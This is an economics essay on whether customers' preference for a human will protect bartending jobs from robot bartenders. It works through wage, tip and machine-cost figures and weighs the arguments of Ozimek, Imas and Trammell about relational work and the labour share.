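# Will automation spare jobs whose value lies in being human? The case of bartending

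## How a bar chooses between a bartender and a machine

A firm usually automates a job once a machine does it more cheaply than a person. The comparison is harder for some services because the customer is partly paying for the person. A concert audience wants a pianist on the stage, and a regular at a bar may come for the bartender as much as for the drink. The extra amount customers will pay for a service because a person provides it is called the human premium. Economists disagree about how much work this preference will protect as machines improve.

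Bartending is a good test case because bars can already choose a machine, yet most still employ people. According to the psychologist Charles Spence, robots have mixed cocktails for paying customers since at least 2014, when Royal Caribbean put a machine called Makr Shakr on one of its cruise ships.

### What bartenders do and earn

The United States had 756,390 bartending jobs in May 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), the federal agency that surveys employers about jobs and pay, put the mean wage at $19.61 an hour and the median at $16.51. Those figures include tips. Pay varies widely: the top tenth of bartenders made at least $35.47 an hour and the bottom tenth no more than $9.67, according to O*NET's *National Wages 35-3011.00*, which draws on the same survey. (O*NET is the Department of Labor's database of occupations.)

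Bartending jobs have continued to grow in number despite the arrival of cocktail robots. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 512,230 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*, and the number rose by about 48 per cent over the next fourteen years. This probably makes the trend look stronger than it is, because 2011 came soon after a deep recession.

In *Bartenders*, an entry in its handbook of occupations, the Bureau of Labor Statistics forecasts that bartending jobs will grow by 6 per cent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 per cent for all jobs. That would add 44,800 bartenders. The Bureau also expects about 129,600 openings a year, many of them to replace people who leave. Its newer *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that total employment will grow by 3.5 per cent from 2025 to 2035. Data USA, a site that republishes federal statistics, lists growth of 4.97 per cent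 for bartenders and 3.48 per cent nationally, figures that appear to come from the same newer projections.

The Bureau expects growth because population and incomes will rise, and it assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. It warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster, so its forecast does not show that machines cannot replace bartenders.

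The job itself is a bundle of tasks. Six of them matter for the choice between a person and a machine: mixing drinks, serving them, taking payment, checking customers' ages, refusing people who have drunk too much, and keeping customers company. Mixing is the one that robot makers advertise, and it is not the one that ranks highest. In O*NET's *Bartenders*, which scores each task's importance out of 100, mixing cocktails gets 83. Serving wine and beer gets 89, dealing with excessive drinking 91, checking identification 94 and collecting money 95. Washing the glasses also gets 95. (The scores rank importance, and a task can be important without taking long.)

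That list of tasks does not include keeping customers company as a separate item. Company is covered by O*NET's broader work activities, where building and maintaining relationships scores 75, and by its working conditions, where 92 per cent of respondents reported constant contact with other people. The Bureau's handbook does include engaging with customers among a bartender's duties, for the commercial reason that a friendly atmosphere brings people back.

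A robot arm can mix drinks, and a touchscreen can take orders and payment. But someone still has to check IDs and decide when a customer has had enough to drink, and many states and localities require bartenders to take a course in responsible serving for this purpose. A machine may therefore take over only part of the job, and a bar comparing costs has to include the staff it would still need for the rest.

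### The cost rule

Start with an owner who looks only at cost. A bartender costs *w* an hour, counting wages, payroll taxes and benefits. A machine costs *c* an hour: its purchase price divided by the number of hours it will run before it wears out, plus upkeep. Suppose that customers order *n* drinks an hour whichever of the two is behind the bar. Each drink then carries *w/n* of bartender or *c/n* of machine, and the machine saves

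(*w* − *c*) / *n*

on every drink. If the answer is negative, the bartender is cheaper and there is nothing to discuss.

Now add demand. Let *h* be the human premium per drink, so that customers will pay *h* more for a drink from a person than for the same drink from a machine. The owner does better with the person if

*h* > (*w* − *c*) / *n*.

At the point where the two sides are equal, the owner breaks even and has no reason to prefer either.

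Multiplying both sides by *n* gives the hourly condition that *nh* must exceed *w* − *c*. Customers together have to cover the difference between the bartender's hourly cost and the machine's, so each drink has to contribute less when they buy more drinks.

It is easy to use the wrong value for *n*, because manufacturers quote how many drinks a machine can make, while *n* is the number customers order. A bar with 30 orders an hour sells 30 drinks an hour, however fast the robot is. Speed matters only when people are queuing or leaving because of the queue.

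### A worked example

In 2020 a Tokyo pub tried out a robot bartender that cost about ¥9 million, or $82,000. The Japan Times (2020) compared this to the cost of employing a human bartender for three years. Spence says the machine could pour a beer in 40 seconds and make a cocktail in a minute, but concludes from the cost comparison that staff shortages would have to get a lot worse before the investment made sense. The robot's price is real, and the other figures are illustrative.

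A robot that costs three years of a bartender's pay earns back its price in three years, if upkeep is small and it does the whole job. Whether it is a good buy depends on how long it keeps working after that. If it lasts five years, it is cheaper than the bartender.

Suppose the robot runs 50 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for five years. Spread over those 12,500 hours, its price is $6.56 an hour. If upkeep adds $5 an hour, *c* is $11.56. Suppose also that the bartender costs $25 an hour, a little more than the official figures imply. Employers in accommodation and food services pay $3.29 an hour in benefits on top of $14.74 in wages, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Those benefits equal 22 per cent of wages, and adding that share to bartenders' mean pay gives about $24.

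The machine saves $13.44 an hour, which is about 45 cents a drink at 30 drinks an hour and $1.34 a drink at 10 drinks an hour.

So the quiet bar needs a premium per drink three times as large to keep its bartender. Yet company may matter most there, because a bartender with ten orders an hour has much more time to talk than one with thirty. The two bars are equally able to keep a bartender only if customers at the quiet bar will pay three times the premium per drink. They might, if the premium is for time with the bartender, but that is an extra assumption.

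The result depends heavily on the machine's price, which varies widely. Fortune (2023) reported that ADAM, a two-armed drinks robot from the Nevada company Richtech Robotics, cost roughly $200,000. An earlier report in MIT Technology Review gave a price of more than $1 million for the Makr Shakr machine at the Tipsy Robot, a Las Vegas bar, and $115,000 for a later mass-market model from the same maker. The table changes only the machine's price and keeps the other figures at $25 for the bartender, 12,500 hours and $5 for upkeep.

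| Price of machine | Price reported by | Machine's cost per hour | Saving per drink at 30 an hour | Saving per drink at 10 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $82,000 | The Japan Times | $11.56 | $0.45 | $1.34 |
| $115,000 | MIT Technology Review | $14.20 | $0.36 | $1.08 |
| $200,000 | Fortune | $21.00 | $0.13 | $0.40 |
| $1,000,000 | MIT Technology Review | $85.00 | −$2.00 | −$6.00 |

Opening hours matter almost as much. An owner can send a bartender home on a slow Tuesday, but the machine costs the same whether or not it is used. If the bar opens for only 20 hours a week, the $82,000 machine runs for about 5,000 hours in five years and costs $21.40 an hour. The saving at 30 drinks an hour then drops to 12 cents a drink, and there is no saving if the machine runs for less than 4,100 hours.

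Suppose the bar must still pay somebody for half of each hour to do what the robot doesn't, which is to check ages, watch for drunkenness and wipe the counter. That raises the cost of running the machine by $12.50 an hour, to $24.06. The saving falls to 94 cents an hour, or about 3 cents a drink at the busy bar, and almost any human premium would exceed it. An owner with several machines can share one attendant among them, which is easier in an airport than in a village pub.

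### Customers lost and gained

So far we have assumed that *n* is the same whether a bartender or a machine makes the drinks. In practice, some customers may stop coming when a machine replaces the bartender, and others may come to see the machine. The owner has to account for these losses and gains even if prices are the same either way.

Let *m* be the margin on a drink, its price less the cost of the ingredients. If the machine reduces sales by *d* drinks an hour, the owner loses *md* and saves *w* − *c*. The bartender is the better choice when *md* is larger than *w* − *c*. With an illustrative margin of $6, the $13.44 saving disappears once the bar loses 2.24 drinks an hour. That is 7.5 per cent of the busy bar's trade but 22 per cent of the quiet bar's, so the case for the machine is again stronger in the quiet bar.

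A machine can also attract customers, and the extra sales can justify one that looks far too expensive on cost alone. On the figures in the table, a $1 million robot costs $60 an hour more than a bartender. Ten extra drinks an hour at a $6 margin would cover the difference. That is plausible for the Tipsy Robot, which charges $12 to $16 a drink in a city full of tourists and has a machine that can make up to 120 drinks an hour. In a place like that, the human premium is negative because people pay extra to have a robot serve them, though they may not do so on a second visit.

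Speed is valuable at busy venues, where a crowd has little time to buy drinks and every order that a slow bar fails to fill is a lost sale. Axios' *A restaurant robot might mix your next cocktail* (2024) puts ADAM's output at 65 to 70 drinks an hour, while its maker, Richtech Robotics, gives 50 to 60 as typical and 100 as the upper limit. Richtech installed an ADAM at the Texas Rangers' baseball stadium and told Food On Demand that the robot took in more than $32,000 in its first 30 days. That figure is revenue, not profit, and some of those customers would presumably have bought a drink at another counter.

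Sellers of drinks machines promote other benefits besides lower wage costs. Smartbar USA's online *Smartender Financial ROI Calculator* has a field for the hours of labour the buyer expects to cut, but the buyer may enter zero. Other fields cover extra sales from faster service and the liquor saved by ending over-pouring, spillage and unrecorded free drinks. The company gives an industry average of 6 per cent for the liquor saving, or 12 cents on a drink containing $2 of liquor. The 6 per cent is a seller's figure, but even half of it would be noticeable beside a labour saving of 45 cents.

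### Who pays the bartender

The owner pays only part of the $25, because American bartenders earn much of their living from tips. According to the Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #15*, an employer may pay a tipped worker as little as $2.13 an hour in cash and count up to $5.12 an hour in tips towards the federal minimum wage of $7.25. If tips fall short, the employer must make up the difference. The employer may not keep any of the employees' tips.

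So *w* is the sum of *b*, which the owner pays, and *t*, which customers pay in tips. An owner who installs a machine without changing prices saves only *b*, so the saving per drink is (*b* − *c*) / *n*. This depends heavily on where the bar is.

In July 2026 the minimum cash wage for bartenders was $2.13 an hour in Texas, $8.23 in Connecticut and $16.90 in California, where tips do not count towards the minimum (Department of Labor, 2026). The same robot, making the same drinks, costs the owner $11.56 an hour in all three states. That is $9.43 more than a bartender on the minimum cash wage in Texas and $3.33 more in Connecticut. In California it is $5.34 less, or 18 cents a drink at the busy bar.

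These are legal minimums, and owners often pay more. The median tipped restaurant worker earned $10.74 an hour in base pay and $14.48 in tips in September 2024, according to ADP payroll data reported by HR Dive. The data cover all full-service restaurant staff, not just bartenders, but the total of $25.22 is close to the example. The base pay is slightly less than the robot's hourly cost, but adding 22 per cent for benefits raises it to $13.10, which is slightly more. An American owner who pays the median wage would therefore spend roughly the same on either.

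The split between tips and base wages also differs between cities. In ADP Research's *The shrinking value of tips*, tips made up 81 per cent of these workers' pay in Washington, D.C., 76 per cent in Boston and 67 per cent in New York. Base wages were highest in California, at $18.67 an hour in the San Francisco area and $17.12 around Los Angeles, so if bars chose on cost alone, robots should appear there first.

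An owner can also try to turn the old tips into revenue. Axios noted that customers are not asked to tip a robot, which leaves room to raise drink prices. A bar selling 30 drinks an hour would have to add 48 cents to each to collect the $14.48 an hour that the worker used to receive in tips. The average tip at full-service restaurants using the payment firm Toast was 19.1 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, excluding cash tips and customers who tipped nothing (Toast, 2026). That is $2.29 on a $12 cocktail, so customers who used to tip that much would still pay less in total and might hardly mind the increase.

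The saving to use in the rule depends on how far the owner can raise prices to absorb the tip. If prices can rise enough to absorb all of it, the saving is the full *w*, and *h* must include everything extra that customers pay to have a person there, tips included. If prices can't rise, the saving is only *b*, and customers' tips subsidize the owner's cost of employing a bartender. Some of a tip is surely payment for good company, but some is habit, and the size of the tip doesn't show how much is for each.

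### Three reasons a job can survive

A bartender may still have a job for any of three reasons. Machines may be unable to do the work. Labour may be cheap enough that *w* (or *b*, if prices are stuck) is below *c*. Or the machine may be able to do the work and cheaper, but customers may want a person enough to cover the difference.

Of the reasons to keep a bartender, only customers' preference depends on the worker being human. If an owner keeps a bartender because no robot can judge how drunk somebody is, a robot that could do so would remove that reason. The Texan bartender on $2.13 an hour is safe from the $11.56 machine because of the low wage, and would be just as safe if customers didn't care who poured the beer. A higher minimum wage or a cheaper robot could end that protection even if customers' preferences stayed the same. Makr Shakr has already gone from a machine costing over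 $1 million to one costing $115,000.

This makes employment figures hard to interpret. The growth in bartending since 2011 is compatible with all three explanations, and in most bars all three probably apply.

Chili's began putting tablets on its tables in 2013, and customers can use them to order and pay. Adam Ozimek, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, writes in the group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* that, on paper, the waiter's job has been fully automated for over a decade. He argues that the United States still has 1.9 million waiters because customers want human contact.

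Waiters are protected partly because a tablet cannot carry plates or clear a table. It may also help that waiters, like bartenders, are cheap for owners in states with a low cash wage. Ozimek's better evidence is that Olive Garden still sends a waiter to offer to take the order, even though its tablets already take orders, so the company evidently thinks the visit is worth paying for.

Even so, Ozimek does not claim that customers' preference for a person is enough to save a job. Live musicians accompanied silent films until recorded sound put them out of work. In terms of the cost rule, *h* may have been positive all along but smaller than the saving from recorded sound.

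## The case that customers will keep paying for a person

Live music survived recorded sound, although cinema musicians lost their work. Ozimek's essay for the Economic Innovation Group (EIG) begins with an older machine, the player piano, which Edwin Votey invented in 1895. It played tunes from holes in a roll of paper, and a person only had to pump the pedals. Any hotel bar could have replaced its pianist with one more than a century ago, but hotels, bars and restaurants still hire pianists, and hardly anyone uses a player piano.

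Recordings were a much stronger rival, and musicians recognized the threat. After *The Jazz Singer* brought synchronized sound to full-length films in 1927, the Music Defense League set out to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars campaigning against "canned music". Yet more than 200,000 Americans now work as musicians or composers, which Ozimek says is more than at any time since 1850. His most telling example is that bars all over the country still pay bad bands to play, even though anyone can hear the greatest live shows ever recorded for almost nothing.

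A bad live band is better evidence than a waiter that customers will pay for a person, because a tablet can do only part of a waiter's job. A recording can replace all of the band's music, sounds better, and costs less, so the most likely reason for hiring the band is that customers prefer live musicians.

But music is an unusually favourable case. A live concert is what the economist Philip Trammell calls human-intrinsic, meaning that it counts as the same service only if a person performs it. The bartender's company may be human-intrinsic, but the drink sold with it is not, because a gin and tonic made by a machine is still a gin and tonic.

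Ozimek extends the argument to selling. The United States still has 67,500 travel agents despite online booking and 3.2 million cashiers despite self-checkout. These cases are weaker, since a cashier also deters theft and helps when the scanner fails.

Ozimek expects demand for what he calls the human touch to grow as people get richer. Expensive restaurants employ more people per table, with separate staff to pull out chairs, clear between courses and advise on wine. He admits that empirical evidence for the general claim is hard to find. His forecast of a surge in such work assumes that governments redistribute much of the new wealth, because people without money can't pay for the human touch even if they want it.

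### Musicians and horses

Readers of the essay questioned the figure for musicians. One, commenting at EIG, noted that the American population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900, while the number of musicians has grown only two and a half times. The number of musicians per person has therefore fallen by nearly half. If their average pay has kept pace with everyone else's, their share of national income has fallen by the same proportion.

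Another critic went further and concluded that live music may be what economists call an inferior good, something people buy less of when their incomes rise. Americans have become many times richer since 1900 and seem to buy less live music per head.

A defender of Ozimek replied that this confuses two effects. At any given time, richer people buy more live music. Over a century, other things change too, and here the phonograph and its successors arrived. The defender gave horses as a more extreme example. Richer people bought more horses than poorer people in 1880 and still do in 2026, but there are far fewer horses now.

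The critic used the same example to argue the opposite. If horses were a normal good all along and still lost most of their market, being a normal good does not protect anything from a substitute, and advanced AI would be a substitute for human labour. The defender agreed about substitutes, adding Swiss watches as another case, but maintained the narrower claim that people strongly want human contact and will pay for it if they are rich enough.

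The defender is right that richer customers buy more of a service than poorer ones, but jobs can still disappear, as the critic argues. Suppose incomes rise by 2 per cent a year and each 1 per cent of extra income raises demand for a service by 1.5 per cent. Demand then grows by 3 per cent a year if nothing else changes. If a substitute takes away 4 per cent of the market each year, demand for the service still falls.

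The economist Alex Imas has a different answer to the comparison with horses. He is a professor at the University of Chicago and directs work on the economics of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a horse was only an input, since passengers wanted to get somewhere and did not care whether a horse or an engine took them. People differ from horses only if replacing the person makes the result less valuable to the customer. Imas added that his account fails if this effect is too weak or holds for too few jobs.

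Live musicians surely pass that test, yet their number fell relative to the population. The number of bartenders has grown much faster than the population since 2011. But few bars have installed machines to replace them, so bartenders have not yet faced the kind of competition that musicians faced from the phonograph.

### From cheap goods to paid company

Ozimek's cases show that customers can still prefer a person once a machine can do the job, but they don't explain why spending on people would grow enough to employ the workers machines displace. Imas tries to explain why it would in *What will be scarce?* (2026).

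Imas defines a commodity as a product whose value has nothing to do with who made it. People don't enjoy a phone less because they don't know who assembled it. He contrasts commodities with what he calls the relational sector, the goods and services whose value depends partly on the person who provides them. He includes care, teaching, therapy, craftwork and hospitality, which covers bartending.

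He then argues that AI makes commodities cheaper to produce, so their prices fall. Real incomes rise because people can buy everything they bought before and have money left over. On his account, people spend a growing share of that income on relational goods, and employment shifts toward producing them.

His precedent is American farming, which employed about 40 per cent of the workforce in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent today. Machines made food cheap, but people can eat only so much, so they spent their extra income on manufactured goods and later on services. Agriculture's share of the economy shrank even though farms produced more food than ever.

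The case depends on how spending responds to income. Economists measure this by income elasticity, the percentage by which demand for something rises when income rises by one per cent. Suppose a household earning $50,000 spends $500, or 1 per cent, in bars, and its income then doubles while prices stay the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, its spending in bars rises to $707, but the share of income falls to 0.7 per cent. With an elasticity of 1, spending doubles and the share stays at 1 per cent. With an elasticity of 1.5, spending rises to $1,414 and the share to 1.4 per cent.

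Imas's argument depends on a higher income elasticity than Ozimek's does. Any elasticity above zero makes the human touch a normal good, but rising incomes increase the relational sector's share of spending only if its elasticity is above one.

Household budgets offer some support. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2022 survey of consumer spending, the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth. Imas reports that the ratio was much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education. He also cites the economist Joachim Hubmer's finding that richer households devote more of their budgets to labour-intensive products. It isn't clear how much of this spending is for human service, though, since a restaurant bill also pays for the food and the rent.

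Trammell replied to Imas that today's rich are not a good guide to what everyone will buy in a richer future, because technology keeps creating new things for people to buy instead.

### Baumol's cost disease

Prices can push spending in the same direction as incomes do. The economist William Baumol observed that some work hardly gets more productive. A string quartet, for example, needs as many players and minutes to perform a piece as it did in Schubert's day. The performance still gets more expensive, because musicians' wages have to keep up with what they could earn elsewhere. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

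Suppose a bartender and a glass factory worker each earn $25 an hour. The bartender serves 30 drinks an hour, so the labour in each drink costs 83 cents. The factory worker makes 10 glasses an hour, so the labour in each glass costs $2.50. If the factory then doubles its output per worker and wages everywhere double to $50, the labour in a glass still costs $2.50, but the labour in a drink costs $1.67. The bartender still serves 30 drinks an hour, but serving a drink has become twice as expensive relative to making a glass.

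If drink prices rise and customers keep buying nearly as many drinks, bars take a larger share of their spending. Imas regards cost disease as good news for employment because more and more money goes to work that resists automation. Such work resisted automation in the past because machines could not do it, but he argues that work in the relational sector will resist it because customers value having a person do it.

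But higher wages also give a bar that can buy a robot a reason to do so. In the earlier example, the robot cost $11.56 an hour and saved 45 cents a drink in a bar selling 30 drinks an hour. If wages double and the robot's cost stays the same, the saving rises to $1.28 a drink. If customers would pay a human premium of 50 cents a drink before the raise, that would be enough to keep the bartender. But if the premium doubles along with their incomes, it reaches $1, which is less than the saving, so the owner does better with the robot. To save the job, the premium would have to rise to more than two and a half times its old level while incomes doubled.

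The cost disease therefore helps the bartender only if customers' attachment to being served by a person grows considerably faster than their incomes. Imas thinks it might, for reasons related to status. But first he needs to show that rising incomes have driven such shifts in the past.

### How much did rising incomes matter?

For this, Imas relies on Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), who set out to separate the effect of incomes from the effect of prices. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, a draft of their 2021 *Econometrica* paper, divides the economy into agriculture, manufacturing and services. It fits a model to data from 39 countries since the Second World War and to household surveys from the United States and India.

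Their demand equation implies a simple relation between the shares of spending that go to any two sectors. Call services sector 1 and manufacturing sector 2, and let *s* stand for a sector's share of spending and *p* for its price. Then

log(*s*₁ / *s*₂) = *k* + (1 − σ) log(*p*₁ / *p*₂) + (1 − σ)(ε₁ − ε₂) log *G*

where *k* is a constant that reflects tastes and *G* rises with real income. The symbol σ measures how readily buyers switch between the sectors when relative prices change, and each ε governs how strongly demand for a sector responds to income.

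The price term is Baumol's effect. When σ is below one, buyers do not switch much to cheaper alternatives, so a sector that becomes relatively expensive takes a larger share of spending. The last term is the income effect. If ε is larger for services than for manufacturing, services gain share as people get richer, even if relative prices stay the same.

Comin and colleagues found that services had the highest income elasticity and agriculture the lowest, and that the differences stayed similar at different levels of income. In older models, economists had usually assumed that the income effect fades as countries grow rich.

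Imas says that income effects account for over 75 per cent of the observed pattern of structural change. The draft instead attributes to them over 73 per cent of the movement of employment between sectors within countries, as predicted by the model. The difference matters a little because the model's predictions do not capture everything that happened. Economists also disagree on the number. Comin and colleagues acknowledge that Timo Boppart's earlier study of American data found that demand and supply contributed about equally.

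Even the lower estimate would leave incomes with a large role, and this is the best-supported part of Imas's argument. But the evidence covers services as a whole, not the relational sector specifically. Services include banking, telephone networks and software as well as bars and nursing homes. Richer people wanted more services, and for most of the period only people could provide many of them, so we can't tell from the data whether customers wanted the service or the person.

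The value of σ may also be higher for the choice between a robot and a bartender than for the choice between manufactures and services. An evening out is a poor substitute for a washing machine, so it makes sense that households do not switch much between the two sectors, but a drink from a robot is a much closer substitute for a drink from a bartender. If σ is above one for that choice, the price term changes sign, and bartenders lose share as they become relatively expensive.

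### Wanting what others cannot have

To explain why the elasticity should be especially high for work done by people, Imas draws on the French thinker René Girard, who held that people want things partly because other people want them. Unlike hunger, which ends with a full stomach, the wish to have what others can't has no limit. Imas concludes that as people get richer they will spend more on things that are scarce, and that human involvement makes things scarce.

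*Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) reports the experiments behind the first half of this argument. In one, 118 volunteers from a university pool had the chance to buy a T-shirt designed for the experiment. They sat in groups of four, six or eight, and each wrote down the most they would pay. The experimenter then drew a price at random. Anyone who had offered more than that price bought the shirt at the price drawn, and everyone else kept their money. This procedure gives people a reason to answer honestly, since a low offer risks losing a shirt they want and a high one risks overpaying.

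In some sessions the experimenter first rolled a die to exclude one, two or three members of the group from buying. The remaining members offered a median of $5, compared with $2.50 in sessions where everybody could buy. Imas cites this doubling in *What will be scarce?*, but in their introduction Imas and Madarász describe the increase as nearly 50 per cent.

The effect was smaller in a later experiment that more closely resembled an ordinary shop. One hundred people bid online for a print of a painting by one of the researchers. Each made one offer assuming that everyone could buy a print and another assuming that a random draw would let only 60 of them buy one. The median offer was $4 in the first case and $6 in the second. Imas's essay says it nearly doubled, but the published figures show a 50% increase.

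In the most informative test, Imas and Madarász told some of 446 online participants that the people who might be barred wanted the print at least as much as they did. This group offered 68 cents more when three people might be barred than when one might be. About half of the group raised their offers as exclusion increased, 29 per cent did not change them, and a fifth lowered them. Among participants told that the others wanted the print less, the number who might be barred made no significant difference to offers. So buyers were not simply treating a restricted sale as a sign of quality.

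None of this involved AI or personal service. Imas bases the link to human work on a study with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints that the researchers described as involving AI to different degrees. Being one of a kind, instead of one of many copies, raised the value of human-made prints by 44 per cent and of AI-generated prints by 21 per cent. Imas interprets this to mean that buyers see anything AI has made as endlessly reproducible, whatever the seller says about the number of copies.

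He gave Patel a different account of the result, comparing a single print with a run of 500 and saying that the number of copies made "no difference" to the value of the AI version. That conflicts with the 21 per cent increase in the other account, so one of the two must be imprecise. In both, being unique adds more value to human work than to AI work.

The 44 per cent is how much more buyers would pay for a human-made print if it were the only copy. Some of that increase would also occur for a machine-made print, so the figure isn't the premium for human work itself. Suppose that a human print and an AI print would each sell for $10 if there were many copies. As single copies they would sell for $14.40 and $12.10, so uniqueness would add $2.30 more to the price of the human print. The two prints may not start at the same price, however. Imas told Patel that buyers valued the single human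 print much more highly than the single AI one, but that the human print's price fell a lot when there were 500 copies.

### Does a drink work like a print?

Art is like service in that people care who made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which the same paintings received lower ratings for beauty, profundity and worth when researchers labelled them as AI-made. The labels lowered ratings even among people who said they could not tell the works apart. Suggested reasons include the effort behind a work and a sense of connection with its maker. A customer could also value a bartender's effort and feel a connection with them.

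People can like something less and still pay as much for it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) ran an experiment with 654 people using real money. Participants said they preferred stories by people, but they spent as much time and money on a story labelled as AI-written. Abel and Johnson reported in the technology magazine Stuff (2025) that almost 40 per cent still said afterwards that they would have paid less for AI's work. The two researchers concluded that studies of people's opinions are a poor guide to what people will pay.

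Market data look better for human makers, at least in one trade. On CGTrader, an online marketplace where designers and architects buy 3D models, one in six uploaded models is AI-generated, but these make up only 2.6 per cent of sales and $1 of every $90 in revenue, according to Fortune (2026). On those figures, an AI-generated model sells for less than half the average price. Quality may explain part of the gap, though, since an architect has good reason to avoid a model with faulty geometry, whoever made it.

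Customers also have to know who did the work. ProMarket (2026) describes research in which listeners enjoyed AI-generated music, and even preferred it, until they learned what it was. A bar has an advantage here because customers can see who is serving them, though not always who mixes the drinks. An owner could put a mixing machine behind a wall, have a friendly person serve the drinks, and keep most of the premium with fewer staff.

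The exclusivity findings are harder to apply to bartending. The owner of a print can enjoy for years the thought that nobody else has one, but a drink is gone in half an hour, and the bartender makes another for the next customer. In an ordinary pub, anyone of legal age with $12 can buy one, so there is little exclusion to produce the effect that Imas and Madarász measured.

A bartender's attention may be a closer match, because a bartender talking to one customer cannot talk to another, whereas a chatbot can talk to everybody at once. Being remembered by name also sets a regular apart from a stranger at the same counter. This is a reasonable extension of Imas's idea, but the experiments did not test it.

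Exclusivity sells at the top of the market, but the scarce thing there is admission rather than a human bartender. Imas and Madarász discuss nightclubs that turn people away even when there is room inside. Their classic example is Studio 54 in Manhattan, where crowds lined the street hoping for the chance to pay to get in. A club with a robot behind the bar could be just as hard to enter, and the customers inside would still have what the people outside wanted.

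The evidence from art therefore makes it plausible that customers would pay more for a human bartender, but a percentage premium from an auction of prints cannot be used to estimate how much more they would pay per drink.

### What Imas does not claim

Imas argues that spending and employment in rich countries will shift towards the relational sector, and that this will keep labour a substantial part of the economy. But he thinks the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, may well shrink.

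The relational sector can grow while the labour share falls. Suppose that relational goods account for 25 per cent of all spending, and that workers receive 75 per cent of spending on them and 55 per cent of spending on everything else. The labour share is then 60 per cent, close to its actual level. Now suppose that machines take over the rest of the economy completely and that relational goods double their share of spending to 50 per cent. Workers receive 75 per cent of that half and none of the other, so the labour share falls to 37.5 per cent.

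Imas notes that land, energy and computing power may also remain scarce and take up much of people's income. He is less confident about poorer countries, many of which have grown by making commodities for rich ones.

The argument also holds only if customers have money to spend. In an earlier essay, Imas described how automation could shrink an economy if the owners of capital already have all they want and displaced workers cannot afford to buy anything. He now thinks the desire for exclusive things makes this less likely, because the owners would keep finding something to buy from other people. That might keep some bartenders in work, but their trade would be different from today's if most of the people who now drink in bars could no longer afford to.

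Machines wiped out a great many artisans, which is also a problem for Imas's argument. He replies that most households were then too poor to turn down machine-made goods, such as shirts, that met the basic need at a tiny fraction of the old price. He expects people to pay for the human element again once such goods cost almost nothing. In *Someday we will all be artists* he adds photography as a precedent. People had long admired painters for reproducing reality, but painting survived the camera, which could do it for them.

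This reply can explain why handmade shirts disappeared, but it makes the theory difficult to test, because a defender can blame any decline in artisans on households not yet being rich enough. It also fits poorly with the musicians, whose numbers per head fell over a century in which Americans became much richer.

### Who are the 50 million?

Imas considers the relational sector already large. He says that education, care, hospitality, therapy and various local services together employ nearly 50 million people in the United States.

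The figure counts everyone who works in those fields, including many who never meet a customer, such as hospital billing clerks, hotel laundry workers and restaurant dishwashers. Diners, for example, do not pay extra to have a person wash the dishes.

Workers who do meet customers may have their jobs because machines can't do the work, rather than because customers prefer a person. Parents hire childminders partly because no machine can safely look after a toddler. Patients may well prefer a human nurse, but even if they had no preference, hospitals would still need nurses to lift patients, find veins and notice when something is wrong.

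The count may also leave out some workers. Ozimek's sales staff and insurance agents work outside the fields that Imas lists, and some of their customers surely want to deal with a person. So the human premium could protect more or fewer than 50 million jobs.

"We don't have data to say, 'Here are relational jobs, here are not,'" Imas conceded to Patel. He said a job can belong to the relational sector even if machines do nearly all of it. His example is a doctor who no longer fills in forms or works out the diagnosis but still delivers it and comforts the patient. The job counts as relational if patients will pay more for a person to do this. But a doctor who spends the whole day on such conversations can see many more patients, so a clinic might need fewer doctors to treat the same number of people. Likewise, a bar that keeps one host and lets machines pour might need fewer workers to serve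 the same number of customers.

Imas wants a study in which people choose between versions of a service at different prices, with machines doing all the work in one version and a person doing a particular task in another. For a bar, the versions might be a drink that a machine mixes and serves, one that a machine mixes and a person serves, and one that a bartender mixes and serves. For each task, researchers could then compare the difference in what customers would pay with the difference in cost.

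## The case that better machines will draw customers away

Ozimek and Imas argue that many customers would rather deal with a person. Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, accepts this but expects people to spend most of their money on other things. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (March 2026), he concludes that the share of income that goes to workers will probably fall towards zero once machines can do everything people can.

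The standard economic models of automation give the same result. Capable machines come to outnumber people, so their owners earn more in total than workers, much as non-Italians earn more in total than Italians. But those models leave out human-intrinsic services, and Trammell begins by showing how much these services could change the result.

### How a mild taste for people could raise the labour share

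Suppose people consume only two things, goods from machines (*K*) and services from other people (*L*). Trammell measures their satisfaction as

*u*(*K*, *L*) = 10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

As *K* grows, e^(−*K*) (where e is about 2.718) shrinks from 1 towards zero, so machine goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, while human service can provide only 1. People in this model can live very well without any human service.

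Prices depend on how much satisfaction one more unit would bring, since buyers would otherwise switch from one thing to the other. One more unit of machine goods adds 10e^(−*K*) to satisfaction, and one more unit of service adds e^(−*L*). The number of machines can grow, but there is never more than one worker per person, so the table keeps *L* at 1 and lets *K* grow.

| Machine goods per person | Satisfaction from one more unit | Share of spending that goes to labour |
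|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 99% |

When machine goods double from 5 units to 10, the value of one more unit falls to about 1/150 of what it was. People then spend almost nothing on machine goods, and nearly all income goes to people who sing, play football or keep customers company.

Human service is also a luxury in this model, in that richer people spend a larger share of their budgets on it. In the row with 5 units of machine goods and 1 of labour per person, if the average budget is 1, machine goods cost about 0.1 a unit and labour about 0.5. A poor buyer at first gets far more satisfaction per dollar from machine goods, and buys only those up to the fourth unit. After that, another unit brings no more satisfaction per dollar than the first bit of labour would. Four units cost 0.38, so anyone with less than 38 per cent of the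 average budget buys no labour.

Above that level, people buy both. Someone with the average budget spends 52 per cent of it on labour, and someone with twice the average spends 68 per cent. The share approaches five-sixths for the extremely rich.

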